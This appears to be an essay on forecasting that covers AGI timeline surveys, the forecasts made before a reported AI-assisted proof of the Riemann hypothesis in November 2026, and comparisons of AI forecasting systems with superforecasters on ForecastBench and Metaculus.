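Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, cannot yet be checked against results. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed these forecasts for RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, using language models to write most of the first draft. They found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates. Between two large surveys a year apart, the median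 forecast for when machines would beat people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

The same survey shows how much such dates depend on the question. When the organizers asked about the full automation of labour, the median was 2116. Employers might take a long time to adopt machines that could do every job, but 69 years is a very long delay. Sarma and colleagues also report that wording alone can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. They advise governments to use forecasts to build scenarios, and to decide in advance which developments would make them change their plans. One such development would be AI systems completing, without help, software projects that take several weeks.

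The expert panel's forecasts have changed more slowly. Its members rated AI's likely importance by 2040 in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, using a ten-point scale on which level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The specialists' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In spring 2026, the median specialist expected AGI, under a demanding definition, around 2050 if it arrived this century.

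If a group keeps revising its forecasts in the same direction, that is some evidence that its earlier forecasts were flawed. Forecasters who have already allowed for everything they know should be about as likely to move a date earlier as later. A run of moves to earlier dates could be chance, but the forecasters may also have updated their starting point each year while still assuming too slow a rate of progress, as the International Energy Agency did with solar power.

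### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed a rule about where a certain function equals zero. If the rule holds, prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they can be. It became the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, worth a million dollars each. By 2025 only one of the seven had been solved.

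On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI. Understanding AI reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day.

Very few people had expected AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis so soon, but judging how wrong the forecasts were takes care because they answered different questions. On Metaculus, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) covers any of the remaining problems. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability ...* (2024), also on Metaculus, requires the AI to work on its own and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Play-money markets included *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem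 before 2030?*, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* and *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (autumn 2026) collects the last forecasts made before the proof.

| Date | Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Metaculus, 16 people | An AI working independently solves a Millennium problem | Median July 2036 |
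| July 2025 | Play-money market, 173 traders | AI solves a Millennium problem before 2030 | 31% |
| October 2025 | Play-money market, about 20 traders | Nobody proves the Riemann hypothesis by 2028 | 86% |
| November 2025 | Metaculus, 21 people | Someone settles the Riemann hypothesis | Median December 2059 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus, 230 people | AI solves the next Millennium problem | 38% |
| December 2025 | Play-money market, 25 traders | OpenAI is first to prove the Riemann hypothesis, before 2027 | 5% |
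| June 2026 | Metaculus, 17 people | An AI working independently solves a Millennium problem | Median December 2035 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus, as Mowshowitz reports | Someone settles the Riemann hypothesis | 2040s |
| Autumn 2026 | Superforecasters, as Understanding AI reports | Someone solves a further Millennium problem in 2026 | 10% |
| A week before the proof | Metaculus, as Mowshowitz reports | Someone settles the Riemann hypothesis | 2035 |

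The Metaculus median of December 2059 was off by 33 years, but it came from only 21 people, some of whom may not have updated their answers for a long time. It also didn't rule out an early proof. If the chance had been the same every year, that median would imply about 2% for the following twelve months, a penalty of 5.6 bits. Laplace's rule of succession, applied to 166 years without a proof, gives 0.6% and a penalty of 7.4 bits. The Metaculus forecasters therefore already considered a proof more likely than the historical record alone implied. Superforecasters who gave 10% in the autumn of 2026 received a penalty of 3.3 bits.

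A question's wording could make forecasters look right about an event they had not foreseen. In its second survey, the expert panel estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Dan Mayland, one of the superforecasters, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he gave only 2% for 2027 because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before accepting a solution. His forecast will almost certainly earn an excellent score, even though OpenAI solved one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026.

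Mayland gave 40% for 2030, compared with the panel's median of 20%. He relied heavily on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Press reports later suggested that Hassabis meant Navier–Stokes. Hassabis was right about the date to within a few months, though a competitor solved the problem first.

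Public signs of progress on the Riemann hypothesis itself came late. In August 2026 Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described a real advance on prime numbers but judged the hypothesis no closer to a solution. On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians saw as a step towards the full result. On 16 October, 35 days before the full proof came, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, still guessed that it might come in 2050.

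A few people had been much closer. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt $200, at even odds, that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026. A story posted online in July 2026 had it fall on 21 November 2026, one day after the actual release, and had the halting problem and Gödel's theorem fall the following February. The story came that close to the date by luck, as H. G. Wells did with 1933.

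The proof was an underrated event. Mathematicians had discussed the possibility for more than 150 years, and forecasters had asked specifically whether AI would find it, but nearly all of them expected it later than it came. No forecaster seems to have described anything like the method Alpöge and Claude used. In March 2026 Tao said that the problem probably needed a new kind of mathematics, or a new link between separate fields, which was about as much as anyone could say without doing the mathematics. By Alpöge's account, the argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov had used on a related problem, but replaces an essential step with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found mostly familiar ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof but thought at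 first glance that this one was very different.

This fits the narrower version of Popper's argument, since people could forecast the discovery but not its content. They may not understand the content for some time. The New Indian Express reports that Tao said afterwards that mathematicians had so far learned almost nothing from the proof.

The surprise affected other forecasts. Within about a week, traders on betting markets raised the odds from 5% to more than 50% that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the change an overreaction. Traders also put the chance of a verified answer within 37 days at 16%, which he considered too high.

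### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts themselves. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters. Its questions are either generated automatically from data series such as share prices or taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The best of these, from the company Cassi AI, searches for news, writes its own sub-questions and combines the answers of several models.

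The lack of a detected difference does not show that there is none. The human forecasts also dated from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how those people would have done on later questions, and such estimates become less reliable with time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, gave these weaknesses more weight in *Not So Fast*. It noted that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although discussion and updating are a large part of what makes them accurate. It also suspected that AI systems were mainly copying market prices. In an earlier test, one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

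Good Judgment's objection about copying is serious, although the company has a commercial interest in making it. *The copier line* compared ForecastBench's entrants with someone who simply copies the market price. No entrant clearly did better after allowing for the 527 comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, but the superforecasters had not shown that they added much to the price either.

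Live contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang had spent less than 150 hours building the winning system. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot a 15% chance of winning, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A single cup has about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect on the result.

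Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), from Metaculus, is the best current comparison of bots with professional forecasters. Ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

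In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute extended a straight-line trend on its benchmark and expected AI to match human forecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). That forecast looks good, but it is less clear what happens after parity. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have predicted that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits everyone's accuracy and good forecasters are already near the limit. The results so far are consistent with that prediction, but they are also consistent with the possibility that bots have only just caught up and are still improving.

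### Can AI systems think of the outcomes themselves?

In all these tests, someone other than the forecaster wrote the questions. Mowshowitz describes a case where this mattered. Before hearing of the Riemann proof, Claude gave a 0.05% chance of one appearing in a window of about 40 days, and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. The logarithmic rule penalizes its 0.05% forecast by 11 bits. Claude's worst mistake, which it recognized afterwards, was overlooking that someone might be asking because the proof had already appeared.

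AI systems propose some possibilities themselves. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, and Good Judgment uses AI to help draft questions for its human forecasters. But nobody seems to have published a good test of whether a model, given only a subject and a date, can list the developments that will matter. Researchers could ask models and people for fifty developments each, set the lists aside for two years, and then compare them with a list of important events compiled by someone who had not seen the earlier lists. Counting the items that only one model proposed would also give a Good-Turing estimate of how many new ideas another model would add.

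Asking a model to pretend that it is 2023 avoids a two-year wait for outcomes, but the model may still use what it knows about later events. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study in which this method left a 52% gap in Brier scores between models pretending not to know the outcome and models that did not know it. Fischhoff's students also had trouble ignoring the outcome they had been given for the British conflict with the Gurkas.
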